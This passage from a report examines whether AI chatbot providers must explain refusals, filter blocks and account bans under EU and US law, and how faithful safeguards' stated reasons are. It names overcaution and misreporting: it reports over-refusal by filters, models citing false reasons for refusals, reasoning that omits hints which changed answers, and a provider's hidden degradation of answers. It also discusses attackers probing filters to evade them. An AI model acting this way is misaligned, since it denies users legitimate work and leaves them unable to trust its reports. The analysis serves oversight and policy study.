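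A Belgian case had a similar result. Stolle's *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* (2024) describes how Meta reduced the reach of a politician's Facebook page. According to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, a court in Ghent found that Meta had broken the GDPR by failing to disclose the automated decision-making, its logic and its expected consequences. But the case gives little help to an ordinary user who wants to show a significant effect, because a politician depends on public reach far more than most people do.

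### How far the Digital Services Act covers chatbots

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web" and is therefore a "hybrid service" that meets the definition, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million people who use the search function are only some of ChatGPT's EU users. They consider it an open question whether the Commission will designate the chat function separately.

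The designation does not give users a right to reasons or an appeal, because Articles 17 and 20 apply to hosts and platforms. It does require risk assessments, which Slaughter and May explain must cover adverse effects on fundamental rights. These include freedom of information, so OpenAI may have to examine whether its filters block too much lawful material. This is close to what Douek wants from regulation. It could reduce wrongful blocks for many people, but it would not tell a person why ChatGPT refused their particular question.

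That person would have to show that the chatbot is also a hosting service. In an earlier post for the London School of Economics, Vermeulen and Lemoine suggested that a model's provider could be storing prompts at the user's request, and that even the model's answer might count as information "provided" by the user because the user's query prompted it. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) also classifies ChatGPT as a host because it stores feedback to personalise its results.

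Bassini and Palumbo are more doubtful in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026). They point out that users supply only the prompt and the AI generates the rest, which makes the provider look more like a publisher than an intermediary. They still favor applying the Act to generative AI for practical reasons. In *Reconceptualizing Information Society Services (ISS) in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), Ershad Tavanadoost argues that the existing categories cannot adequately describe such services and proposes a new one.

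There is a fairly strong case that a chatbot provider hosts saved conversations and uploaded files, since it stores them much as an online drive does. But a host must give reasons only for the restrictions listed in Article 17, and a refusal does not fit neatly among them. When the model only declines, the user's prompt usually stays visible in the conversation, so the provider has not hidden or removed anything the user provided.

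A classifier that cuts off an answer is a better candidate, but only if the answer counts as the user's information, which is the boldest part of Vermeulen and Lemoine's suggestion. A user could also argue that a block suspends the service "in part". That argument is weak for a single refused prompt, but stronger for a virologist whose every question triggers a filter. It might also cover a downgrade that keeps a conversation on a weaker model, although the user can usually switch back.

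Article 17 fits an account ban much better, because it expressly covers suspending or closing accounts, and a provider usually imposes a ban because of what the user typed or uploaded. If the chatbot is a host, the provider must give the banned user a statement of reasons. The GDPR may also help, since losing an account is more likely to have a significant effect than losing one answer. However, the Uber drivers had lost access to paid work, and a court might be less sympathetic to someone who can subscribe to a competitor the same day.

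The right to complain under Article 20 applies only if the service also makes users' information available to the public. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that generative AI products typically do not. Private chats would then fall outside Articles 20 and 21, while a store of customised chatbots that users publish could fall within them. OpenAI mentions appeals only for people who build GPTs, which matches this distinction, though it may have other reasons for doing so.

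Anthropic takes a narrow view of its own duties. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) accepts that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the Act and says that the official reporting templates do not always suit such a service. The report's overview does not list those aspects, but the enforcement it describes for them includes blocking web addresses in search results and acting against accounts. It presents the protections trained into the model separately, as measures that also apply outside the Act's scope. This is consistent with treating bans as covered and the model's own refusals as not covered, though a regulator or court could disagree with that reading.

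### Changes to EU law

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, but this right will seldom apply to refused prompts. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The relevant high-risk uses include recruitment, exam grading and credit scoring. A filter on a general chatbot is not among them, although a chatbot that a public office uses to assess benefit claims might be.

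It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and an amendment in force since July 2026 does not appear to have changed that date. But the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* covers the agreement behind it. For the uses Article 86 refers to, the rules on which systems count as high-risk now apply from 2 December 2027, so the right probably has little practical effect before then.

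Article 22 of the GDPR may also change, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite it as part of the Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objects that the proposal abandons the present structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. Several member states wanted to keep that structure. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise that keeps it but makes the contract exception easier to use, since a company could rely on it even if a human could have made the same decision.

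This would remove one legal obstacle for a provider that bans accounts automatically, but users would keep the right to human intervention that comes with the contract exception. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, so the existing Article 22 remains in force for now (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

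### Duties to give reasons in the United States

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22 for private companies, but lenders have long had to explain refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, a lender normally has 30 days to notify a rejected applicant. It must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, and an AI user learns about as little from a refusal based only on a classifier's category.

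The law does not require lenders to offer an appeal or a human reviewer, though a separate statute lets people dispute errors in their credit reports. Credit refusals show that companies can give specific reasons for large numbers of automated decisions, but lenders have an easier task than AI providers. A credit model typically uses named inputs such as income and missed payments, so the lender can identify which ones lowered the score, while a prompt classifier's only input is the text.

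Florida and Texas tried to impose wider duties on social media companies in 2021. Florida required a written notice within seven days, with a "thorough rationale" for removing the content and an account of how the platform had found it. Texas required platforms to give a reason for removals and to decide appeals within 14 days, not counting weekends. Technology trade associations challenged both laws under the First Amendment.

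The federal appeals courts disagreed. The Eleventh Circuit blocked Florida's explanation duty as too burdensome, noting that YouTube had removed more than a billion comments in a single quarter of 2021. The Fifth Circuit upheld Texas's duties. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both judgments because neither court had examined the full range of services and activities that each law covered. It left the lower courts to decide, for each service or activity, whether the required explanations unduly burden the platform's expression.

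Neither law covers a refused prompt, because both concern content that users post on social media. A state that required AI companies to explain refusals would face the same constitutional objection. A short automatic notice naming the rule would be easier to defend than a thorough rationale for every block, since software can produce it at almost no cost. Without such a law, an American user depends mainly on what the provider promises. A company that advertises an appeals process but never reviews the appeals might face a claim for deceiving consumers.

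### Duties by type of decision

| Decision | GDPR | Digital Services Act | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal written by the model | Usually none, because the effect is too small | Probably none | No specific duty |
| Block by a classifier | Explanation and human intervention only if the effect on the person is significant | Disputed; a statement of reasons at most in a private chat | No specific duty |
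| Downgrade | As for a block, but a significant effect is harder to show | Weak case for a statement of reasons | No specific duty |
| Account ban | Explanation and human intervention if the ban is fully automated and significant | Statement of reasons if the service is a host; complaint system and outside body if it is also a platform | Mainly the provider's own terms |
| Removal of a chatbot that a user published | Depends on the effect on the user | Statement of reasons, complaint system and outside body probably apply | Mainly the provider's own terms |
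| Automated refusal of a loan | Explanation, and human intervention where the lender relies on contract or consent | Not covered | Specific principal reasons, but no appeal |

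## Telling the user about a block and how much to disclose

The law requires no notice for most refused prompts, so the provider decides whether to tell the user about a block. Users can't appeal a block they don't know about, however good the appeals process is. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it gave users no notice for one kind of request, but abandoned that practice within two days.

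### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic published a system card, a 319-page safety document, with Fable 5 on 9 June. It described filters that openly passed flagged cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker model. The safeguards for requests about building the most advanced AI models were hidden. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original wording, which stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful, for example by modifying the prompt. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

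Anthropic had several reasons for the restriction. In its *System Card* (2026), it worries about speeding up other developers, who might build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected some developers to ignore the terms, and a classifier would stop them too. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic also had a national security reason, which was to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips.

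*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explains why it kept the restriction secret. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It could aim a hidden safeguard at a narrower set of requests and launch it sooner, with very few false positives.

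The critics included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, calling the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy, because Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. The researcher Nathan Lambert called the loss of access "appalling". But *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, describes the visible filters as frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and the hidden one as the damaging part.

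Ready explains the practical problem best. He runs a small travel app and trained some of its AI components himself. If Claude gave him bad advice about one of them, he could not tell whether Claude had made a mistake, the problem had no solution, or a hidden policy had taken effect. A user who is refused can at least go elsewhere, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may build it into a product.

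Secrecy also made Anthropic's claim of very few false positives hard to test. Users could not report wrongful restrictions they could not see, so the company would have had to rely on its own checks.

The restriction stayed in place, but Anthropic announced on 10 June that it would make these safeguards visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and the user would see this every time. Software that calls the model through the API, the interface for developers, would receive a reason for the refusal. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff."

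Anthropic warned that the change might mean more false positives for users while it refined the classifiers. Honest AI developers may therefore meet more wrongful blocks than under the hidden version. They are probably still better off, because they can now switch models, complain or rephrase. However, as with Opus 5, they can contest a block only by sending feedback, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, so they are told about the block but have no real appeal.

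### What each level of detail lets a user do

A notice can include only the fact that a request was blocked, or more detail, up to the model's reasoning. Each added detail lets the user make an argument they couldn't make before.

| What the notice discloses | What the user can now do |
|---|---|
| A block occurred | Stop looking for some other fault, use another service, report the block |
| The policy category | Recognise a gross mistake, find the right verification programme |
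| The rule | Argue that the request falls outside the rule, or that the rule is wrong |
| The passage that triggered it | Explain the passage, or remove it and continue |
| The model's reasoning | Dispute a specific assumption, such as that the user does not own the system being tested |

Many services offer little more than the first level. Runware's *What does a content moderation error mean?*, a help page for developers who generate images, lists broad categories of forbidden content and advises users who suspect an error to adjust the prompt and try again. This treats every block as the user's fault, and it is poor advice when the offending text came from a file or search result that somebody else wrote.

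Naming the category of a block helps users recognize errors. A user who is converting text files and sees "biological harm" knows at once that the filter has made a mistake. Anthropic now returns a category to developers, whereas an earlier version of its documentation told them to expect no refusal message. But users whose block fits no named category get only the first level of disclosure.

A user needs to know the rule to dispute a borderline case. Anthropic warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger its category for AI development. If Ready's ranking model triggered it, knowing only the category would give him little basis for an appeal, because his work is AI development. The system card is more specific, and mentions pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and the design of AI chips. With that wording, he could answer that a ranking model for a travel app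 is none of these.

A provider may not always be able to give the rule or the passage behind a block, because a whole conversation may have triggered the classifier rather than any one rule or sentence. In that case the honest course is to name the category and the material the classifier was run on. Disclosing the model's reasoning is a separate problem, because that reasoning may not be what caused the block.

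A notice at any level of disclosure should include some useful details that reveal almost nothing about the filter. One is a reference number, so that a reviewer can find the decision. Another is the stage at which the block happened. An image generator can turn a harmless prompt into an image that a filter then removes. A user who knows that the filter blocked the image can try the same prompt again, but if it blocked the prompt, retrying it unchanged is probably pointless.

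The notice also has to reach the person affected. When a company builds its product on someone else's model, the refusal goes to the company's software, and its developers decide what to display and can easily leave something out. In Anthropic's system, once a conversation has fallen back to a weaker model, later requests that allow fallback can go straight to that model for about an hour. These later responses include the name of the model that answered but not the marker that records a switch. A developer who displays a notice only when that marker appears will tell the user about the first answer from the weaker model but not about the later ones.

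### What notices achieve

The best-known evidence comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators remove posts and sometimes explain why. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, examined a sample of 32 million posts. They sorted the explanations by topic and used regression models to relate them to users' later behavior, including how often they posted and how often moderators removed their posts. Many explanations taught users community norms. Users who received explanations had lower odds of another removal, and explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

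*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019), a companion study based on users' own reports, found that people who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. Neither study was an experiment. Moderators chose who received an explanation, and they may have chosen people who seemed willing to learn.

More recent work suggests that the effect depends on the offence. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They counted users as compliant if they neither sharply reduced their posting nor kept breaking rules. Users moderated by bots were the most compliant and the least likely to withdraw. Longer explanations were associated with less resistance after routine violations, but could backfire after serious ones. Zhou and colleagues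 tested 480 such interactions between wording and circumstances, and only 33 remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Bots may also handle more trivial cases than human moderators do, which may partly explain the higher compliance.

The finding about bots suggests that users of AI services can respond well to an automated message. The lower rate of later removals is harder to apply to these services. On Reddit, it is good news if users who receive an explanation stop having posts removed. On an AI service, a similar drop in blocks could mean that honest users learned what the rule covers or that malicious users learned to get past the filter. Zhou and colleagues note that even the Reddit evidence leaves it unclear whether users who receive explanations accept the norms or circumvent them.

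*Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) followed two large Reddit communities for 13 months, covering 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users, and found that people who saw explanations addressed to others went on to post more. Private chats lack this additional benefit because nobody else sees the notice. A provider would have to publish anonymised examples to get a similar effect.

The closest evidence on AI products comes from *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, in which Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the late-2024 policies of 14 tools that generate text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. Only five clearly described an appeal short of legal action, and most of those appeals covered account restrictions, not blocked prompts. Only three tools invited feedback on moderation of content that a user thought questionable.

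Gao and colleagues then collected Reddit discussions about moderation of creative work such as stories and pictures. They randomly sampled 130 of the 1,123 relevant posts and coded them along with 3,839 comments. Users gave many examples of filters stopping plainly malicious requests, and some welcomed this. But users of five of the six tools discussed also complained that explanations were unclear. They typically received a generic notice of a policy violation or a statement that the system could not help. Some users asked the chatbot to explain the block and received nonsensical answers.

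One user described redoing a message ten times to find the words that had triggered the block, which used up a limited allowance of messages. Another had received so many unexplained warnings that they gave up on things they wanted to try for fear of getting another. OpenAI banned a third user over images made with its generator DALL-E, and the user took five months to recover the account.

People go to Reddit when they are irritated, so these posts show what kinds of failure occur but not how common they are. Some services have also improved since 2024. Still, counts of appeals don't include users who stopped trying.

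A participant in the interview study *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that TikTok's notices only refer to its Community Guidelines and offer a button to appeal, after which "you don't know" what happens.

### What happens when every decision needs a statement

Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms above a certain size must also send their statements of reasons to a public database. The European Commission opened it in September 2023, and researchers have been auditing it since.

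Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. That is about 3.5 million a day, so software must have produced nearly all of them. The researchers compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a large share of the data was inconsistent, with X's data the worst. They also found that the database's fields did not always suit what the platforms needed to report.

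Kaushal and colleagues analysed 131 million statements from November 2023 and found some gains in transparency, but they considered compliance problematic because the form gives platforms wide discretion. Drolsbach and Pröllochs studied 156 million statements from two months that autumn and found that TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X. Most decisions involved automation, yet X reported none. That same autumn, X's automatic detection system flagged Danny Mekić's post and restricted his account.

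An auditor can find such contradictions only because the law requires every platform to fill in the same fields. AI providers could publish a similar record of their blocks, with the category, the stage and the outcome of any appeal. But the EU database does not contain the posts, so nobody can use it to check whether a given removal was right. A form completed millions of times a day also tends towards stock phrases, so platforms can easily meet a legal duty to state reasons while giving very few users a reason they can use.

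### Whether detailed reasons help people who mean harm

The main objection to fuller notices is that they can help malicious users evade the filter. Someone who learns exactly what caused a block can change that part and resend the request. Even if each notice reveals little, many together may reveal where a filter's limits lie. Anthropic relied on this argument when it hid the limits on Fable 5. The argument applies more strongly to a notice that quotes the offending passage than to one that only announces a block.

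The objection is sound, but its weight varies a great deal between cases. Suppose a more detailed notice is worth *G* to a wrongly blocked user, but raises a malicious user's probability of eventually succeeding by *q*, and that success causes a loss *M*. If *h* is the share of blocks that hit harmful requests, the extra detail is worth giving when (1 − *h*)*G* is greater than *hqM*. In the invented example of a filter for rare attacks, about ten blocks were wrong for every one that was right, so the detail is worth giving if *qM* is less than about ten times *G*.

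If the detail saves an honest user 10 dollars' worth of time, the expected extra loss per malicious user has to stay below about 100 dollars. A filter against crude jokes easily meets that condition. For a weapon that could do a billion dollars of damage, *q* would have to be below one in ten million, and nobody can estimate a probability that small with confidence. This supports giving less detail when the potential harm is more severe. A service could quote the passage when it blocks profanity, state the rule for most cyber requests, and name only the category for biological weapons.

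Gao and colleagues recommend that services blocking certain words publish the full list. In their example, a user who wanted a portrait believed that an image generator had banned "headshot" because of its violent meaning. Publishing that word would do little harm, but under a graded system, a provider would withhold any list that protects against mass-casualty weapons.

A weakness of grading is that the classifier itself picks the category. If it mistakes a harmless identifier for weapons content, the user gets the least detailed notice because the mistake was so extreme. But the category alone can expose this kind of mistake. A programmer who has never asked about biology learns a great deal from it, while someone trying to make a weapon learns little because they already know the subject of their request. The rule is also fairly safe to disclose if the provider has published its policy.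 A notice begins to help both kinds of user substantially only when it includes the passage and the reasoning.

Providers can reasonably give verified users more detail about a block. A hospital's security team that has proved its identity has something to lose if it misuses a detailed explanation, and the provider knows whom to hold responsible. However, attackers may steal a verified account, and students and independent researchers often lack the documents to get one. Every user should therefore get an adequate notice that names the category that applied, with further detail for verified users.

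For the most dangerous subjects, the provider can give the full reasons to the reviewer and withhold them from the user, much as an EU judge can examine trade secrets that the applicant may not see. Users then cannot rebut the reasons as Eldridge did, because they have not read them. The reviewer can partly make up for this by asking the user a question, such as what a particular file is for, without explaining why it matters. That takes longer, so it suits bans and repeated blocks better than single prompts.

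Providers can also make probing expensive. Anthropic charges API customers for some refusals that arrive before any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charges apply in the categories of biology, AI development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, which Anthropic chose because false positives are rare in them. A customer who is wrongly blocked still pays, which is one more reason to give that customer enough information to avoid a second refusal.

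There is little public evidence on how much any of these details helps attackers. They can learn from even a bare refusal that an attempt failed, so withholding details can slow them down but will rarely stop a patient one. For nearly every block, it seems sensible to give at least the category, rule, stage and reference number, and to add the passage wherever the possible harm is modest.

### Two notices for the same block

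Suppose that the user with 160 badly encoded files is blocked again, this time because encoded text in one file resembles malware. A weak notice might read:

> This request appears to violate our Usage Policy. Please revise your prompt and try again.

The user has nothing to revise, since the prompt only asked for a conversion. A better notice would be:

> An automated filter stopped this task while the model was reading your files. It flagged *import_041.txt* under our rule against creating malware. Your message did not cause the block. You can continue without this file, or ask a person to review the decision. You do not need to prove your identity. We reply within two working days. Your reference number is 4471.

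The second notice identifies the file but not the exact text that was flagged. The reviewer receives that text along with the classifier's score. Someone who had hidden malware in the file would learn only that the filter had flagged it. The honest user can open the file, find an old company logo stored as text, and say so in the appeal.

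## Checking that the stated reason is the real one

The owner of *import_041.txt* can contest the malware flag by showing that the encoded text is a company logo. That evidence resolves the problem only if the filter blocked the file because the text looked like malware. If the filter blocks encoded text of any kind, a reviewer may accept the evidence, but the filter will still block the next file that contains an encoded logo.

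### How safeguards produce a rationale

Some services use a classifier to score text for each category of harm, and ordinary code then returns a fixed label or a prewritten sentence for any score above the threshold. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a filter that developers can run on any text, works this way. The label correctly names the category whose score triggered the flag, but it doesn't show which words raised the score. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the endpoint flagged biographical text about Joe Biden's family as violence. The text described the car accident that killed his first wife and daughter.

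A service can also have a language model explain a decision afterward, even if a different model made it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that draft policy-based explanations for reviews and appeals. If such a model is given only the case and the verdict, its explanation isn't based on how the verdict was reached. If asked to justify a wrongful block, it will probably produce a respectable reason.

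*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents LR-Guard, a safeguard that links its explanations more closely to its decisions. It decides without writing anything, then reconstructs its reasoning in words from its internal numerical state if someone asks. One annotator compared 100 reconstructions with the written reasoning of the "teacher" model that LR-Guard learned from. Most kept the teacher's meaning and agreed with LR-Guard's verdict, but a reconstruction could do both and still misstate what led LR-Guard to that verdict.

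In the third method, a safeguard model reads a written policy and a conversation, then writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, is one such model. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested it with the policy and required output format as developer instructions and the conversation as the user's message. A language model generates each word from all the text before it, so the reasoning can shape the verdict. But that text also includes the request, so the verdict may depend directly on the request, regardless of the reasoning.

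A provider also can't assume that a safeguard applies the policy it receives. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky. The specialised safeguard Llama Guard scored 0.14 and its underlying general model scored 0.44 on a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Giving Llama Guard the full Bluesky policy did not close the gap.

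### Faithful reasons and plausible reasons

A rationale is faithful if it names what actually caused the decision, and plausible if readers find it convincing. The violence label on the Biden text is faithful but not very plausible. A polite refusal that cites a text's length can be plausible even when length didn't cause the refusal. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) therefore scores the two separately. For faithfulness, it tests whether the change a model proposes flips the model's own prediction. For plausibility, it measures how far the explanation overlaps with the evidence human annotators marked.

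Editing a request and rerunning it can test whether a safeguard's rationale is faithful. Let *b*(*x*) be the share of repeated runs in which the safeguard blocks request *x*. Let *x*₁ be the request without the feature that the rationale cites, and *x*₂ the request with only that feature. If the rationale is faithful, *b*(*x*₁) should be much lower than *b*(*x*), and *b*(*x*₂) should be about the same.

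A rationale fails the first comparison if it cites a factor that didn't affect the decision, and the second if it omits one that did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example of such an omission. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and its explanation cited occupation as the dominant factor without mentioning race or marital status. The model reversed its prediction when the experimenters changed the person from white and never married to Black and divorced.

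### Refusals that blame the length of a text

Dai and her colleagues studied the reasons models give for refusing. About every two weeks in the summer of 2025, they asked models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the pages and GPT-5 1.2 percent. The researchers sorted the stated reasons into four types: the text was too long, it broke a content policy, it contained claims the model could not verify, or it carried a legal risk such as defamation.

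The models applied these reasons inconsistently. GPT-4.1 cited length in 69.8 percent of its refusals. It called the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China too long to repeat. That page was longer than 97 percent of the pages, but GPT-4.1 had repeated longer pages in more than 380 instances. When the researchers cut refused pages to 19,000 characters, roughly the median length, the model repeated some of them and refused others, still citing length. The models sometimes cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licences allow copying. They also refused some pages by saying that the events described came after their training data ended, yet they repeated many other pages about such events.

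This doesn't prove that length played no part. The Uyghur refusal also described the passage as "sensitive", and the model may refuse texts that are both long and sensitive, in which case the stated reason is incomplete rather than false. Refusals also vary by chance. GPT-4.1 never refused the page on anti-abortion movements during regular monitoring but refused it in 75 of 100 repeated runs. A single run in which a longer page gets through is therefore weak evidence. The shortened pages are better evidence, because the model kept citing length after the researchers had cut most of the text.

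### Reasoning that leaves out what changed the answer

These refusals were short statements to the user. Reasoning models write much more before they answer, but their reasoning can still leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025, Anthropic tested this by adding hints to questions and checking whether models that followed a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often did not, with mention rates as low as 25 percent.

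Young examined 12 open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1. Anyone can download these models and see their full reasoning. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that a hint had suggested. Young searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" when the hint was a professor's opinion.

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
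|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

For GPT-OSS-120B, the general model on which OpenAI based the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, the hint appeared in the reasoning in 93 percent of cases but in none of the 819 answers. A provider that sends users a model's closing explanation instead of its reasoning may therefore leave out what decided the case. The method is crude, because a word search can't distinguish a passing mention from an admission of influence, and some of the wrong answers may have been mistakes that happened to match the hint.

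The faithfulness of a model's reasoning also depends on what influenced its answer, so a provider can't rely on a single figure to decide how far to trust the model's reasons. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B's faithfulness rate, as judged by a language model, was 96 percent for hints about how a grader would score the answer, but 16.7 percent for hints that pushed it to stay consistent with an earlier answer.

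Whether a model's reasoning discloses an influence also depends on where the influence came from, which is a concern for safeguards that read files and search results. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models signs of a user's preferences, such as political views, then asked for their opinions. The signs appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output, such as an email chain. When their answers followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to record the decision to follow it in their reasoning if the sign came from the tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it.

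If safeguards behave the same way, their reasons will be least complete when the offending text came from a file, which is also when the user most needs help finding it. But a safeguard that blocks something under a written rule is following its instructions, so it may be more likely to state the cause than a model that has used a leaked answer.

Safety judgements can go unmentioned too. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied models that overrode a source document they were supposed to follow. Claude's reasoning usually included an argument that the source was misinformation, while GPT-4o's typically covered the document's structure without mentioning the override. A user who saw Claude's reasoning could at least dispute the claim of misinformation.

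*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* is more favourable overall, concluding that a model's explanations of itself help people and other models predict what it will do. Explanations can be useful on average and still be wrong in many individual cases. The average may be enough for someone designing a safeguard, but an appeal concerns a single decision, and the explanation for that decision may be one of the wrong ones.

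### Tests on safeguard models

The most direct evidence on safeguards comes from small open models. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) had a safeguard write its reasoning again for the same inputs, and the majority verdict changed on only about 5 percent of them. Na also read the safeguard's internal state at early, middle and late points in the reasoning. A simple statistical model trained to recognise the verdict from the late state could also recognise it from the early one. Na concludes that the safeguard decides first and the reasoning may only justify the result.

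Stable verdicts alone would not show that the reasoning has no part in producing them. A careful accountant who adds up a column ten times gets the same total each time, yet the adding still produces the total. Na's training comparison is stronger evidence. Na trained two versions of one model on the same data. The version trained to reason before its verdict scored 81.35 out of 100, and the version trained to give only the verdict scored 81.42, so the reasoning did not improve accuracy. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), Na repeated the rewriting test on a safeguard that also reads images, and 2.5 percent of the verdicts on text and 7.8 percent of those on images changed.

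Even if a safeguard reaches its verdict before it writes its reasoning, the reasoning may correctly describe what caused the verdict. A doctor may recognise measles at a glance and then accurately point to the rash. Na's results mean a provider can't treat a rationale as faithful just because the safeguard wrote it before stating the verdict.

Sometimes the rationale contradicts the verdict. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found safeguards that identified a request as harmful in their reasoning and then allowed it, and others that described a request as harmless and then blocked it. A user blocked in the second way could quote the rationale in the appeal.

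The way developers train these models may contribute to the problem. Wang and colleagues created training examples for their safeguard by giving a teacher model each input with the correct verdict and asking for a rationale, so the safeguard learned from justifications of known answers. They discarded examples in which the verdict did not follow from the rationale, and added a training step to tie the safeguard's internal reasoning to its decision process. Both kinds of contradiction became less common.

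Few developers appear to test whether the stated reason is the real one. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) observes that existing reasoning safeguards generally lack an analysis of whether their explanations are faithful.

### Three checks a provider can run

A provider can test a stated reason by removing the cited feature and running the safeguard again. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) did this with language models that match patients to clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the record so that the stated reasons no longer applied. The best system then changed its decision in 65 percent of cases and the worst in 27 percent. Asking one model to list what would have to change raised its rate only from 49 to 58 percent.

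A clinician judged only about 80 percent of a sample of the edits valid. If every faulty edit had left the decision unchanged, the best system's true reversal rate would be about 81 percent (65 divided by 0.8). Even then, nearly a fifth of its rejections would have stood after their stated reasons were removed. Matching patients to trials differs from judging prompts, but both tasks apply written criteria to a document.

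The reverse check keeps what the rationale cites and removes the rest. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and Guttag (2026) deleted the concepts that a model's explanation had not cited as reasons for its answer and asked the question again, which made the explanations more faithful on two datasets. A safeguard can do the same unless the deleted text is needed to understand the rest.

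Building such checks into a system seems to help. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that sorts money-laundering alerts. The changes listed as decisive in the model's output flipped its decision 41 percent of the time without the checks and 58 percent with them.

Another check is to submit the same request several times and compare the stated reasons. If a safeguard blocks a request ten times and gives four different reasons, some of them are probably improvised, although a request that breaks several rules could also explain the variation.

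The third check requires the safeguard to quote both the rule and the part of the request that breaks it. Ordinary software can then confirm that each quotation is exact, which catches invented rules and words that the user never wrote. This check can't establish that the quoted rule influenced the decision. Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to support their verdicts with excerpts from a policy of 177 rules, and 40 percent of the rules were cited by neither model. Many of those rules may not have applied to the posts, but models may also tend to cite a few familiar ones.

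The clinical-trial study also presents a system in which the decision always follows from the stated reason. A language model translates the criteria and the patient's record into logical statements, and a separate program uses them to derive the decision and the conditions that would reverse it. A provider could use this for rules with clear parts, such as a rule that depends on whether a verified user is testing a system they own. But a language model would still have to judge whether a piece of code resembles malware, and that judgement could be as opaque as before.

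### Checking the block on the encoded logo

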